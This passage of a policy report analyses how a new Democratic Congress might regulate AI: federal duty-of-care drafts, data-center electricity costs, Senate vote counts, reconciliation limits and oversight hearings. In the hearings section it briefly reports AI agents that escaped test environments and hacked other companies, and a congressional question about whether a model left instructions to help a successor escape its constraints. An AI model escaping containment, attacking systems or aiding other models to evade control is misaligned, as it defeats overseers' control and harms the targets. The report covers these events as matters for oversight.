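Senate negotiators also had a draft, which *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described in mid-September, citing Reuters. It would place a duty of care on AI companies, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, and let the federal government block unsafe models. These federal duties look stronger than those House Democrats fought over in June, but the draft makes the same concession to the industry, which is that it would override state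 AI laws.

### Electricity bills and faster permits

Schumer, who expects to become Senate majority leader, said at an event in Washington on 5 November that protecting consumers from energy costs linked to data centers would be one of his priorities. The trade news site Broadband Breakfast reported on 3 December that Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, planned one "mega" bill covering data centers' electricity costs, water use and secrecy.

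Neither plan came with a public explanation of how it would keep household bills down. State regulators set most household electricity rates, so Congress cannot easily order a local utility to charge data centers more and households less. Congress could direct the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees high-voltage transmission between states, to assign the cost of new lines to the data centers that need them. It could also attach conditions to federal energy money.

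Electricity costs are the AI issue most likely to attract Republican votes. Husted and Speaker Johnson both backed bills on the subject before the election. Electricity is also part of the cost of living, so Jeffries could bring the issue up early without changing his priorities.

Beeton (2026) reports in *Elections Have Consequences* that a bill to speed up energy permits passed with Democratic votes during the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress. Some people on the left saw this, and the party's decision to keep its leaders, as signs that little would change.

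The vote is in tension with Democratic advertisements against data centers, which need the power that faster permits would provide. But new power plants and transmission lines can lower household bills if supply grows faster than demand. That depends largely on whether data centers use most of the new electricity, and the effect on bills also depends on who pays to connect them. A Democrat could reasonably vote for faster permits and then for Schumer's consumer protections, though the industry would get the permits before consumers got the protections.

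### A new agency or a new committee

El-Sayed's proposal is more ambitious than any of these bills. During his campaign, he called for an independent agency to oversee AI regulation, with power to police AI developers. A standing agency could update testing standards as models change, whereas Congress might take years to amend a law. But it would need a budget, specialized staff and a leader, whom the president would probably nominate. El-Sayed will be one of the Senate's newest members, so he will need a senior colleague to take up the idea.

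Senate Democrats have been debating how to move quickly. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported a proposal for a select committee, which the Senate creates for a particular subject. AI bills now fall to several committees, including Commerce for technology companies, Judiciary for liability and Armed Services for military use, and a select committee could consider these subjects together.

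The Senate can set up such a committee without the House or the president. But select committees often can only investigate and recommend, in which case the bills would still go through Commerce and the other committees. Senators who want guardrails quickly might save time by letting Cantwell's committee start in January.

### The sell-off of 5 November

Technology shares fell on Thursday, 5 November, two days after the election. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite stock index dropped 5.5% to 24,315, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026).

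Wilkins attributed the fall to fear of regulation and called it the Nasdaq's largest single-day loss in history. That can be true only in points, and a drop in points looks bigger now because the index is so much higher. In percentage terms, the index fell about twice as far on the worst days of 1987 and 2020.

The explanation is also incomplete. Claims Journal attributes the sell-off both to concern that the new Congress would slow AI development and to fear that the enormous spending on AI would not earn enough to justify it. Reuters's report on the day's trading, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), adds a third cause, worry about how companies were financing the expansion. Investors who doubted that data centers would pay for themselves had a reason to sell whichever party had won.

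Nobody can say exactly how much each of these causes contributed to the sell-off, partly because they affect each other. For example, a one-year delay hurts a company that borrowed to build a data center more than one that paid in cash. The politics that Reuters described in its report on trading also concerned data center construction, so the sell-off is weak evidence that investors expected Congress to require safety tests.

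### The votes Democrats have

Democrats had won 259 House seats by 3 December, with three races undecided, according to Beeton. They led the national House vote by 14.2 percentage points, and Jeffries will have the largest Democratic majority since the 1992 election. He can pass a bill without Republican votes even if about 40 Democrats oppose it.

On 7 November, Democrats had 54 Senate seats and Republicans had 44, according to ABC News' *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (2026). Alaska and Mississippi were still too close to call, with the Democrat narrowly ahead in both, so the next table gives a range. It assumes that every member votes and every Democrat supports the bill.

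| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 259 to 262 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 54 to 56 | 4 to 6 |
| Pass a bill in the Senate | 51 | 54 to 56 | None |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 to 262 | 28 to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 54 to 56 | 11 to 13 |

Getting an AI bill to Trump is therefore difficult but realistic. Four to six Republican senators might support a bill on electricity costs, and perhaps a testing bill if it preempted state laws. Overriding a veto would be much harder, because it would take about one in six House Republicans and at least one in four Republican senators. The June draft had three Republican sponsors in the House, and an override would need roughly ten times as many, all voting openly against their own president.

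Democrats might not all vote yes, either. A bill with preemption could lose Democrats who oppose preemption, as the commission's leaders did in June, but a bill without it could lose the Republicans. For each Democrat who votes no, the party needs one more Republican vote to override a veto or end debate.

Adam Green of the Progressive Change Campaign Committee, which backs left-wing Democrats, wants the party to abolish the filibuster, Freking reported. A simple majority of senators could do that. The 54 Democrats could then pass an AI bill without Republican votes, but Trump could still veto it. Schumer would not say whether he would try to abolish the filibuster.

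Green thought a veto would be "perfectly fine" because it would help Democrats in the 2028 election. Schumer similarly said a veto "will show the divisions" between the parties. If Democrats expect a veto, they can write an AI bill that includes everything their voters want and leaves out preemption, but if they want a law before 2029, they have to offer something to Republicans and probably to Trump.

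Ed Mills, an analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, thought the odds of legislation were "much higher than people anticipate" because a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition. The July breach had not built that support, although most Republican voters said in an October Reuters/Ipsos poll that they wanted stricter regulation. A crisis might have to hurt many people before it moved 11 or more Republican senators. Having a finished bill by then would help Democrats, since a law written in a panic could easily address the wrong problem.

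### Why a budget bill cannot require safety tests

Democrats plan to make early use of reconciliation, a procedure that lets some budget bills pass the Senate by a simple majority because senators cannot filibuster them. Tim Kaine of Virginia, who will chair the Senate Budget Committee, said Democrats would "start to set it up as soon as we swear in in January" and that he expected a bill around March or April. Beeton reports that the bill would restore the health insurance subsidies and reverse cuts to Medicaid and food assistance.

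Reconciliation suits these measures because they change how much the government spends. It is a poor fit for safety rules because of the Byrd rule, which lets a senator object to any provision that does not change spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its purpose. The provision is then removed unless 60 senators vote to keep it.

If Democrats added a provision to Kaine's bill prohibiting companies from releasing a frontier model before independent experts had tested it, fines for violations might bring the government a little money. But the provision's purpose would be safety, so a Republican could object, and Democrats would again need 60 votes.

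Democrats could try to make the rule a condition of federal funding. Republicans tried a similar approach in 2025, when their budget bill tied broadband funds to a moratorium on state AI laws. The provision reached the Senate floor, where senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it. This approach works less well for safety tests, because the companies that build frontier models may not need the money enough to accept the conditions.

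A reconciliation bill could still help with AI, mostly through economic measures. Democrats could fund government testers, pay for retraining or income support for workers who lose their jobs to AI, or tax data centers and AI companies. The accounts of Kaine's plan mention none of these measures, and Trump could veto this bill too.

### Adding AI rules to bills that must pass

As another route, Mills suggested adding AI rules to the routine bills that Congress has to pass each year. The annual defense bill and the bills that fund federal agencies are the obvious choices. Even a president who would veto a standalone AI testing bill may hesitate to veto a defense bill that includes soldiers' pay.

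Congress has enacted AI legislation over a Trump veto before. In December 2020, at the end of his first term, Trump vetoed the defense bill over provisions unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode him. The bill included the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. But that act mostly coordinated federal research, which few companies or politicians had any reason to fight. Binding duties for OpenAI and Google would meet much more resistance.

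The route has two other drawbacks. These bills still need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so Republicans can demand the removal of an AI provision before the bill reaches Trump. Negotiators usually finish the defense bill in December, so a provision attached to it could wait almost a year.

Funding bills offer a quicker but more limited option. Congress can bar an agency from spending money on a particular activity, and Democrats could use this power to stop the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force from challenging state AI laws. That would protect existing state rules without Congress having to agree on federal ones.

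If Trump refused, Democrats would have to give way or let part of the government shut down. Schumer has defended the party's earlier shutdown over health care, saying "people knew we were on their side". That would be harder to say of a shutdown over a litigation task force. Democrats will probably want to save this leverage for fights over Medicaid and insurance subsidies.

### Hearings and documents

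Democrats can investigate AI companies without Trump's signature or any Republican votes. Greg Casar said the week of the election that AI executives should testify under oath. In a memo to the Progressive Caucus, he wrote that Democrats should also go after "powerful forces outside of government", including AI companies that he said were putting jobs and lives at risk.

Casar's efforts over the summer show how little power he had while Republicans ran the House. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes two August letters, signed by 51 House Democrats, about AI agents that had escaped test environments and hacked other companies. In the letter to OpenAI, they asked 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints, and set a deadline of 24 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions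 and a 24 August deadline*).

That is an excellent question, because outsiders cannot discover the answer but OpenAI could check its own records. Both companies provided some information, but Casar complained in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Greg Casar, 2026) that neither had been as open as the letters asked. Because a deadline set by members of the minority has no legal force, he could do little more than ask again.

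In October, Zoe Lofgren and other senior Democrats on House committees wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX, which had absorbed Musk's xAI. They asked the companies to describe their security practices and report any cases in which their AI tools had taken actions their designers did not intend. Claims Journal mentions no replies in its 6 November account.

These letters are more useful than a question about a single breach because, if all five companies answer, Congress can compare their answers and see whether what happened at OpenAI was unusual. But each company can decide what counts as unintended. One might report every agent that deleted the wrong file, while another might report only agents that attacked someone, which could make the more honest company look more dangerous. Committee staff would have to set a common definition.

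Lofgren is seeking to chair the House Science Committee and said Democrats wanted "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation". From January, the committees' new chairs can back up the October requests with subpoenas. A committee could demand OpenAI's internal records of the July breach, compare them with what the company told Casar in August, and then question executives under oath about any differences.

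A company can still delay after it receives a subpoena. If it refuses to comply, the House can hold it in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and Trump's Justice Department might decline. The House can sue instead, which may take years. Most companies prefer to negotiate over which documents they hand over, partly because a public refusal would make them look like they have something to hide.

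Himes and Meeks can start from a public admission made at an earlier Senate hearing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged there that people had smuggled the company's most powerful AI chips to China, according to a 3 December report linked from Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026). Republicans still ran the Senate then, so the admission was not a result of the new majority.

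Democrats may also want to hear from people below the chief executives. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that 20 House Democrats wrote to Altman in October about OpenAI's firing of safety researchers. They asked him to protect whistleblowers and continue the company's model pause until independent oversight existed. Altman can ignore both requests, but in January a committee can invite the researchers to testify. A subpoena would give them stronger grounds to speak despite any confidentiality agreements they signed.
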